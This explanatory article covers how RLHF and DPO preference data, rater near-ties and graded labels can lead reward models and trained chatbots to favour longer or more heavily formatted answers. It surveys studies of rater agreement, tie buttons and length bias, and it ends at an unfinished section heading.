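# How length, tone and formatting decide human preferences between nearly equal AI answers

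## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human choices. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a large collection of these picks shapes how the finished model writes. Sometimes one answer is plainly more accurate or useful, but when the two are about equally good, the rater may pick the one that is longer, more confident in tone or more neatly formatted. How much this affects the model depends on how developers convert the picks into a training signal and how much of the rater's reasoning that signal retains.

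The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence that recommends going to bed at the same time each night, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. The other has a title, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for daily habits, a one-line rule and a closing remark about seeing a clinician. Both are correct, but the long answer adds some advice, such as getting morning light. One rater might choose it for that content, while another who saw no real difference might choose it because it looked more thorough. The dataset would hold the same entry for both raters, called a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

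### From picks to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference pairs a routine part of chatbot training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a version for Atari games and simulated robots, in which contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long. OpenAI teams later applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions of all kinds.

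The text versions start from a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. Developers sample two or more answers to each prompt, and raters pick the best or rank them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts which ones people will prefer. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score highly. The cycle can then repeat with new answers from the improved policy.

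A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. In place of a prediction of the next word, it outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. Raters supply choices and never supply such numbers, so the developers need a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 means that raters are predicted to choose A half the time. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding five points to every answer's score would leave the predictions unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)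 warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the logistic loss over all preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and, if such picks recur, past each other. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's score. The push is about 0.05 for a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by three points, and 0.5, about ten times as much, for a pair with equal scores. So a pick between two answers that the reward model scores equally has a large effect on it, even if the rater couldn't tell them apart. If the answers differ mainly in layout, the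 reward model can fit the pick mainly by changing how it scores layout.

A single choice has little effect, because choices in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of equally good answers, where only one answer in each pair has bullet points. If they choose the bulleted answer 50 times, the best-fitting score gap is zero. If they choose it 73 times, the gap is about 1. The gap would also be about 1 if the answers without bullets contained a serious error and raters, some of whom missed it, chose the bulleted answer 73 times. A score gap therefore measures how predictably raters choose, so a weak preference shared by many raters can produce the same gap as a serious error that some of them miss.

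### From scores to a trained model

Once the reward model exists, developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm, in these early projects proximal policy optimization (PPO), to raise the scores of the policy's answers. They don't maximise the score alone. Stiennon and colleagues gave each answer y to a prompt x the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term is the KL penalty. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of this log ratio over the policy's own answers, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have written. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on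 which the reward model learned its scores. When they weakened the penalty step by step, raters at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, while the predicted preference kept climbing. At the far end the reward model's predictions ran opposite to what raters preferred.

The penalty restrains every departure from the starting model, with no special term for style, but it can still allow large departures. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates a known result that the policy maximising the penalised reward gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. With that setting, if the starting model would write two answers equally often and one scores 0.1 points higher, raters would choose the higher-scoring answer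 52.5% of the time, but the optimal policy would write it 88% of the time. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so 88% is an upper bound, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a much stronger one in the model.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same result to develop direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. They inverted the formula for the best policy to write the reward in terms of the policy, as β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to one prompt, so the prompt term cancels, leaving a logistic loss that developers can apply directly to the language model. Training on a preference pair raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one,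 measured against the starting model, and the change is larger where the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. DPO uses the same preference data, so a choice that a rater made because of bullet points enters its loss just as it would enter the loss of a reward model.

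### What the label leaves out

The label in a preference pair has two possible values, and three things that the rater may know don't fit into it.

Developers often ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, then discard that information. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters chose one of two answers and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". For training, Meta converted more than a million of these comparisons into plain chosen and rejected answers. It kept some of the information about the size of the difference by adding a margin to the loss, which requires a wider score gap where raters saw a clear difference. Stiennon and colleagues collected confidence on a nine-point scale, but their loss uses only the choice. Their reward model did better with the low-confidence labels than without them, so a developer who cares about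 overall accuracy has a reason to keep the doubtful picks.

The training signal also omits the rater's reason. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated finished models, they had raters mark invented facts and ignored instructions separately from overall quality. The reward model's loss doesn't use such marks. It uses only which answer the rater preferred, so the model has to learn from many pairs which properties the preferred answers share.

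The label also doesn't record whether the rater was guessing. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good, and trained on those cases as an even split, which pulls the two scores together. They dropped pairs that contractors marked as impossible to compare. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. But *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes an option for indifference as uncommon in human preference datasets, because a tie seems to carry no useful information about either answer.

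More raters per pair would expose much of the guessing, because raters who are guessing will often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the assumption that justifies this in theory, which is that each label is a random draw from a population of raters whose choices follow the preference model. Under that assumption, the draws average out over enough similar pairs, and a pair that splits raters evenly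 does no harm. But if the population favors one kind of presentation, the average will reflect that preference too.

### The claim in four premises

The worry about length, tone and formatting is a chain of four premises:

1. Near-ties occur often in preference data. (A near-tie is a pair whose difference in substance is absent or too small for the rater to detect.)
2. Raters settle near-ties by superficial cues, features of presentation that sway a choice without making the answer better.
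3. They do so in a consistent direction, for instance towards the longer answer.
4. Training turns this consistency into a model that favours style at the expense of correctness.

If raters settled near-ties by formatting but liked bullet points as often as they disliked them, their preferences would not affect the average score. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about DPO training on pairs of equal quality, where labels introduce a bias if they always favour the same side, but not if they are random.

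*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives some direct evidence for a shared taste. It found that length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other measured feature of the answers, after adjusting for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Weights for length and the other features, estimated from first turns, correctly predicted 54.8% of 17,908 choices between two samples from one model later in the conversation, compared with 50% by chance. Two samples from one model are likely to be close in substance, so this test is more relevant to nearly equal answers than the overall association is, and it shows a small effect.

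Meta's data support the same conclusion. The Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness predicted the rater's choice in 80.7% of the pairs that raters had marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those they had marked negligible or unsure. If raters had settled these near-ties by one strong rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, the reward model could have learned the rule and done much better. Perhaps different raters followed different cues, or the paired answers were too similar in length for the cue to apply. Either way, the low accuracy is evidence against a strong common rule in that dataset. A weak one is still possible, and may be enough to affect the trained model, because optimisation can greatly amplify a small score gap.

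Raters may rely on presentation because their instructions tell them to. For a human check of model answers, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) instructed raters to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers were tied on correctness and on the study's other main criterion. Raters could also declare a tie. Without that option, raters following the same instructions would let presentation decide every near-tie.

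The fourth premise contains two claims, and the first is much easier to support. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that longer answers are over-represented among chosen ones and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which preference learning can reward attributes that "predict labels without tracking response quality". But a model may become wordier without becoming less accurate. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and as one of several training stages, another of which uses problems whose solutions a program can check. Showing harm requires cases where raters' preferences conflict with correctness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports one in medicine, where the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer and preference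 was negatively associated with the safety-critical parts of the scoring rubric. This finding doesn't establish that the preferred answers won because of their length, or that a model trained on those comparisons would give worse medical advice.

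## When two answers count as nearly tied

A rater may mark one answer as only "slightly better" because the two are equal in substance, because they differ in a way the rater can't see, or because the rater sees that each is better in some respect and has to decide which matters more.

Equal answers are likely when a question is easy. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, one model may write "Canberra" and another "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a rater will find no difference in content.

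Two answers can look nearly tied when one contains a hidden error. Suppose two models each write a short program to add up a list of prices, and one program stops an item early. Both run without an error message, so a rater who doesn't check the totals will see two good answers. Researchers can build such pairs on purpose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes RM-Bench, a test for reward models that starts with correct answers by GPT-4o and adds a targeted error to each, which may change only one word. People then verify that the original is right and the altered version is wrong.

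*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some raters want the detail and others want the quick reply. This is not strictly a near-tie, because raters can see how the answers differ, but a rater who values both detail and brevity may still hesitate and give the same label they would give a near-tie.

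Of these cases, only a hidden error can lead a rater to choose a less correct answer without noticing. When the answers are equal, neither pick loses any correctness, and in a trade-off, a rater who accepts a less precise answer because it is easier to read does so knowingly. If raters guess when there is a hidden error, their picks cancel out and the reward model learns nothing about the error. But if the wrong answers are also the longer ones and raters tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answers higher.

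### Disagreement between raters

When several raters split over a pair of answers, the simplest explanation is that the answers are about equally good. Zhang and colleagues looked for other explanations in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the scores as a preference. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

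The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, format to 20% and 32%, unclear requests to 20% and 22%, and errors, including invented facts, to 14% and 24%. The shares for all ten causes add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One model introduced itself as a database server, and the other showed a command prompt.

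Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not raters' mistakes. If they are right, a split vote is often a sign of a trade-off. They accept that preference data often favours longer answers overall, but find that individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want, and those disagreements partly cancel out in training.

The percentages have two limits as evidence about near-ties. The researchers left out pairs where raters gave only ties or slight preferences, which is where near-ties are most likely. They also inferred the causes from the text of the answers. A careless click in favour of a long answer would look to them like a preference for detail. Even among themselves they agreed only moderately on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would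 produce and 1 when they agree perfectly.)

Agreement can also mislead. If four raters all miss the bug in the price program and like its tidy layout, they will all choose it. A search for split votes would skip this pair, even though its two answers differ in substance in a way no rater noticed.

### Graded strength labels

Another possible measure is the rater's own grade of the difference, such as the four grades in *Llama 2*. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table gives the share of held-out helpfulness pairs for which the helpfulness model predicted the rater's choice, and the same share for the safety model on safety pairs.

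| Rater's grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Accuracy falls at every step, and Meta reports that raters also agreed with one another more often on clearly different pairs. So the grades indicate how predictable a choice is, but less about why. The lowest grade combines a judgement about the answers ("negligibly better") with a statement about the rater ("unsure"), so someone who has checked both programs and found them equivalent would tick the same box as someone who can't read code. A rater who misses an error has no reason to feel unsure, and may grade the faulty answer as significantly better because it is easier to follow.

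Meta gathered its comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of its chat model as they became available. The share of pairs in the lowest grade rose sharply over time, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes the rise to raters finding it harder to choose between two equally high-quality answers. But Meta had also asked raters to write more complex prompts over time, and errors are probably harder to spot in answers to those. The rise could therefore come from more equal answers, more errors that raters missed, or both.

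*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a more recent graded dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025, has 40,476 samples, with answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. More than 6,400 raters took part. NVIDIA required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering work experience for code. Each rater scored a pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Raters could also mark both answers as invalid, in which case NVIDIA removed the pair.

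Raters cannot enter a zero, so a zero appears only when NVIDIA averages their labels and rounds the result. NVIDIA collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three were still more than two points apart. If three raters give −1, 1 and 1, the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0. If five raters give −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, NVIDIA keeps the three matching labels, and the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous 1 even though the raters were split almost evenly.

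This filtering also affects the reported agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. By the same measure, Zhang and colleagues found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 before any filtering. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the removal of outliers, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 0.890 was calculated after filtering, so it doesn't show how often raters first disagreed.

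The raters' instructions also make near-ties harder to identify in this dataset. Raters who considered two answers tied were supposed to "slightly prefer the shorter one". If they all followed this rule, a perfect tie would look like unanimous agreement that the shorter answer was slightly better, and no rater would give it a zero. Across all grades, the preferred answers were on average 3.6% longer in the multilingual part and 19.4% longer in the code part. That doesn't show that raters ignored the rule, because it applied only to ties.

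Grades may also depend on who supervises the raters. Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and code questions, and their labels cluster around "better" for one answer or the other. Translated managed the multilingual raters, whose labels cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. If the first explanation is right, the same pair could count as a near-tie at one company and a clear win at the other.

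Wang and colleagues leave a pair out of reward-model training when its final label is zero. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the data for DPO, instead enters the same answer as both chosen and rejected, so the pair has no effect. With either method, the pairs that most divided the raters don't affect training, but ties that raters settled by the rule about length still do.

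### Tie buttons

A tie button lets raters report directly that they see too little difference to choose. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the replies, has one. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, the largest with 106,000 votes on 55 text models. In each set, between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

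The ranking systems that Tang and colleagues studied treat a draw as evidence that the two competitors are equally strong, as chess ratings do, and move their ratings closer together. To test this assumption, they ignored draws when updating the ratings, then used those ratings to predict later votes, including draws. Average accuracy rose by between 0.5% and 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. When they instead ignored the same number of votes at random, accuracy barely changed. Draws were also about as common between models with distant ratings as between closely rated ones, except at the widest gaps, where they were slightly rarer.

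The question itself was a better predictor of draws. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Questions with the lowest difficulty rating were 1.37 times as likely to end in a draw, and those with the lowest subjectivity rating were 1.35 times as likely. If 35% of votes were normally draws, a ratio of 1.37 would raise the share to about 48%. Above the lowest rating, difficulty made no reliable difference, so the difficulty result applies only to very easy questions.

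Tang and colleagues ask whether a draw means that two models are equal. For preference data, what matters is whether the two answers are equal, which can happen because the question is easy. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of Australia correctly, and a draw is then the right verdict on their answers but a poor guide to the models' abilities. However, the study didn't check the answers for correctness, so some draws may hide an error that the voter missed. That can happen even with a simple factual question, since people often ask such questions because they don't know the answer. A draw may also mean that the answers were equally bad.

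Zhang and colleagues' experiments give little support for using small gaps between a reward model's scores to find near-ties when a dataset has neither tie buttons nor several raters per pair. They tested reward models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Given one pair on which raters strongly disagreed and one other pair, standard reward models gave the disputed pair the smaller gap only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, a reward model trained on majority votes still gave the answer it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner.

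### Checks by experts

Someone has to know or find out the right answer to tell whether two answers are equally good or one contains a hidden error. NVIDIA let its specialist raters search the internet to check claims, but not consult a language model.

Expertise helps only if raters look for errors and give them priority. NVIDIA asked its code raters to consider comments and coding style alongside the standard criteria, which included correctness. A reward model trained on the 8,857 code samples picked the correct program in 65.5% of RM-Bench's code comparisons and 54.8% of the coding problems in JudgeBench, another test of whether models can recognise correct answers. A reward model trained on only 4,918 science and mathematics samples did better on both, with 68.5% and 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the code raters valued readability, while the tests score only correctness. If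 so, many of the labels reflect a deliberate trade-off between the two. But raters who overlooked bugs would have produced similar results, and the scores can't show how much each contributed.

Planted errors, like those in RM-Bench, avoid part of this problem. When researchers know that one answer is wrong, they can show the pair to raters and count how many choose the wrong answer or call a tie. That count would measure how often raters miss errors of that type, but it would be less informative about the errors models make on their own, which may be easier or harder to notice than a single altered word. Using experts doesn't remove disagreements about taste. Two engineers may confirm that both programs are correct and still differ over how many comments a program should have.

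### Whether near-ties are common

The argument's first premise is that near-ties are common in preference data. Low agreement is weak evidence for this, because raters may also disagree when their tastes differ or when some of them read carelessly. Zhang and colleagues' samples suggest that taste explains much of the open disagreement, but their method can't rule out carelessness. Researchers could help distinguish taste from guessing by showing raters the same pairs again some weeks later. A rater who likes short answers should mostly repeat the earlier choice, while one who guessed should often change it. Researchers could also mix in pairs with an obvious winner, which an attentive rater would almost always get right, to learn whether the guesser was careless or faced two equal answers.

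Declared draws and the lowest grade in Meta's data are better evidence, because in both cases the rater reports seeing little or no difference. Some voters surely press the tie button after a quick skim, but carelessness alone wouldn't readily explain why draws are more common on very easy and very objective questions, where one would expect models to give equivalent answers. Draws make up 30% to 40% of votes, so the premise is well supported if it means that raters often see no clear winner. The votes don't show how many of those pairs contain an error.

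The figures also come from older, weaker models, and it is hard to tell how the proportions have changed since. Better models should give equivalent answers to easy questions more often, and raters may find their remaining errors harder to spot. Both changes would produce more near-ties. But people may also ask better models harder questions, where the answers can differ clearly.

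## When length, tone and formatting are part of quality

A rater who picks the longer or tidier of two nearly equal answers may still have chosen well, because two answers can contain the same facts while one is easier to use. The argument's second premise covers only superficial cues, not presentation that helps the reader.

Length, tone or formatting is part of quality if changing it, with the content held fixed, makes the answer better for its reader. If the change doesn't make the answer better and raters still favour it, the feature is a superficial cue. The result depends on who is reading and why. A table of phone tariffs helps someone comparing prices on a screen, but not someone listening to a voice assistant read it out.

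### Hard cases

A longer summary often covers more. If one summary of a news story says that a bridge has closed and another adds the diversion route, the second is longer, but its content has changed too. A driver who prefers it wants the route, so the choice is about substance. (The early RLHF experiments on summaries ran into this trade-off between length and coverage.)

Repetition is easier to judge. An answer that gives the same advice in its opening, list and closing paragraph takes longer to read without telling the reader anything more. Repetition occasionally helps, as when a recipe repeats an allergy warning at the step where it matters. But a rater who prefers the repetitive answer because it looks thorough is following a superficial cue.

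A table can make an answer more useful without changing its content, and then formatting is part of quality. Suppose an answer gives the price, weight and battery life of four laptops. With a table, the reader can compare prices by looking down one column instead of picking them out of a paragraph with twelve figures in it.

A hedge is usually part of the content. "This mole is probably harmless, but a photo can't rule out melanoma" makes a different claim from "This mole is harmless", and if the photo can't settle the question, only the first is right. A rater who then prefers the second for its confidence has chosen the worse answer. Hedging is also a fault when there is no doubt, as with the capital of Australia. In the clinical cases of *Preferred, Not Safer*, models failed much more often on longer case descriptions but rarely declined to answer or referred the case onwards, so more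 caution could have improved the substance of their answers.

Bullet points can make an argument harder to follow. One example is "The council should delay the tram line, because the passenger forecasts predate the new ring road and the loan depends on them." Splitting this sentence into three bullets would keep its claims but drop the word "because", so the reader would have to work out how the claims connect. A rater who skims may still prefer the bullets. The same layout would suit a packing list, so whether formatting is good depends on the request.

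### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues came close to running this test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They studied five features, including length, list structure and jargon, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any quirks of machine rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

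In one example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of the same three benefits. The paper reports that preference models favoured the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and that reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in about 15%. If both figures describe the same models, people must have preferred the list in roughly three quarters of pairs or more. Many short factual questions suit a list, so it isn't necessarily a superficial cue. The votes only measure what people liked, so to find out whether the lists helped, researchers would also have to measure something like how quickly and accurately people could use the answers.

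Length is harder to change without also changing the content. In the paper's example, a short sentence about exercise becomes a long one that also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. Someone might pick the longer version for the advice about 30 minutes rather than for its length.

### What correlations leave open

Much of the evidence about length comes from existing preference data, where nobody held the content fixed. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 preference datasets. Not all 14 record human votes. One replaces the originally preferred answers with answers by GPT-4, and another takes its labels from a reward model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that chosen answers were longer, but described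 the difference as modest.

Several explanations fit this pattern. Longer answers may contain more useful information, or raters may take length as a sign of thoroughness without checking. Stronger models may also write answers that are both longer and better, so raters who choose only on quality end up picking the longer ones.

Length and quality can be tightly linked in legal writing. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in respects such as analytical depth and precision. When practising lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But that document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so lawyers who chose the higher-level document were almost always choosing the longer one too.

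The researchers then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the length gap reversed. The excellent document in each pair stayed the same, and Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one that was longer than it by about the original gap. If the originals had 1,000 and 700 words, the new version would have about 1,300. The excellent documents won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%.

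To estimate the role of length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document as much as being shorter now hurt it. With L for the contribution of length and Q for everything else:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for L from 5.7 to 20.5 points.

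However, the experiment changed more than length. A 1,300-word memo can contain useful analysis that the 700-word version lacked, and Yang and colleagues say their result can't separate a bias towards length from a response to substance. Their original comparisons also don't clearly show that larger length gaps had larger effects. Lawyers chose the higher-level document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. They may have noticed which document was longer without caring much by how much.

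### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues propose that length affects choices mainly because longer answers carry more information. They divide the quality of an answer z to a prompt x, as a given judge sees it, into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition doesn't depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is how unpredictable the answer remains to someone who already knows the prompt. They assume that D and H add together, and they test experimentally whether changing either one changes the win rate.

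GPT-4 judged answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a common test set. It compared answers that GPT-4 had written under special instructions with GPT-4's ordinary answers, whose win rate is set at 50%. To vary desirability while keeping entropy about the same, the researchers asked for biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or rambling answers, all of which won less than half the time. Answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half the time. Pasting the same answer three times rightly lowered its win rate with GPT-4, but a smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, was much more favourable to the copies. To vary information mass, the researchers asked for concise answers, which won 16.0% of the time, and detailed answers, which won 65.8%.

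GPT-4 also wrote answers within five length ranges, which the researchers compared with its ordinary answers:

| Requested words | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate falls in the last row even though entropy still rises. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent.

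The decomposition doesn't fully separate substance from style. Entropy doesn't measure whether a statement is true or useful, so a few irrelevant facts can raise an answer's information mass without making it more useful. Desirability depends on what the judge accepts, so an answer with an error the judge misses can still count as desirable. The instruction to be detailed also asked for all relevant aspects, so it probably added substance as well as words. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 favors detail and penalizes obvious faults, but they don't rule out a preference for length itself.

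These results are only indirect evidence about human raters, because AI judges can differ sharply from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges preferred the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. In a separate study by Hu and colleagues, 25 people with expertise in language models compared concise and detailed answers with ordinary ones. The concise answers won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%, not far from GPT-4's figures. When the researchers replaced the ordinary answers with ones of similar length, the detailed answers won 56.0% of the time, losing about half of their advantage over an even split. But people didn't judge the answers with altered desirability, so the study doesn't test the decomposition.

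*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates padding from completeness more directly, again with AI judges. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. In other pairs, the longer answer was more complete. Three of the judges favoured both kinds of longer answer. Their scores for the padded answers were between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference, and they picked the more complete answers 88% to 100% of the time.

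Reward models don't always favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a language model to rewrite solutions at two to three times their length with the same final answer. Four of the models picked the correct solution more often when it was the concise one, in one case by 25 percentage points. The fifth, built on an older language model called DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one.

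### Whether to keep a preference for length

If raters sometimes have good reasons to choose longer answers, a reward model that ignores length will not account for those reasons. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) makes this case with data from WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. An ordinary reward model predicted the raters' choices 62.2% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.51. Two methods that almost eliminated the correlation lowered accuracy to 59.1% and 57.9%. One balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data, and the other split the reward into a quality score and a length score and discarded the length score.

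The losses came from pairs where the rater had chosen the longer answer. The ordinary reward model got 19% of these wrong, while the two corrected models got 44% and 45% wrong. On pairs where the rater had chosen the shorter answer, the ordinary model got 64% wrong and the corrected ones got 37% and 39% wrong. Bu and colleagues therefore kept the length score and trained the reward model to weight it according to the prompt. A broad request for an explanation might need a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic taste spicy. This raised accuracy to 63.2%, with almost no overall correlation between the reward model's score and answer length.

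Removing the effect of length lowers accuracy more on some data than on others. On a set of assistant dialogues, the two methods weakened the correlation considerably and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, they lowered accuracy by more than six points. Bu and colleagues' own method also did worse than the ordinary reward model on Stack Exchange and with two other base models, so their remedy is less well supported than the problem it addresses.

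Accuracy in these tests means agreement with raters, so if a rater chose a padded answer by mistake, a reward model that predicts that choice is scored as correct. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" when the rater chose the longer answer, whether or not the question needed a long one. The corrected models' accuracy may therefore have dropped because they lost a legitimate preference for longer answers, or because they stopped repeating some of the raters' errors.

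On one view, developers should respect a preference for detail because readers know best how much explanation they want and how to spend their time. A student may value a second worked example even if it contains no new fact. A developer who removes every effect of length therefore imposes a taste for brevity on people who don't share it, and the lost accuracy matters. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals differ in how much detail they want, which fits this view but also counts against giving everyone longer answers.

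The opposing view is that a preference was a mistake if the rater drops it after checking the content. Someone who picks the longer legal memo because it looks thorough wants a thorough memo. If they learn that the extra pages repeat the first two or cite an invented case, they will probably switch. Their first choice rested on a false belief about the memo, and a developer who trains a model on that choice gives them something they didn't want.

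Both views can accept the rater's informed choice as the standard. Researchers could measure it by letting raters choose an answer, marking the passages that repeat earlier material or contain errors, and then asking the raters to choose again. Raters who stay with the long answer like the detail, and those who switch had mistaken length for content. Even an informed choice may not serve the reader, since people can knowingly prefer an answer that flatters them.

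It is harder to know what to do about raters who don't have time to check the answers. If longer answers usually have more content, choosing the longer one is a reasonable guess. But a model trained on many such choices may learn to write longer answers without adding content.

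## A constant liking for style and a fallback on style

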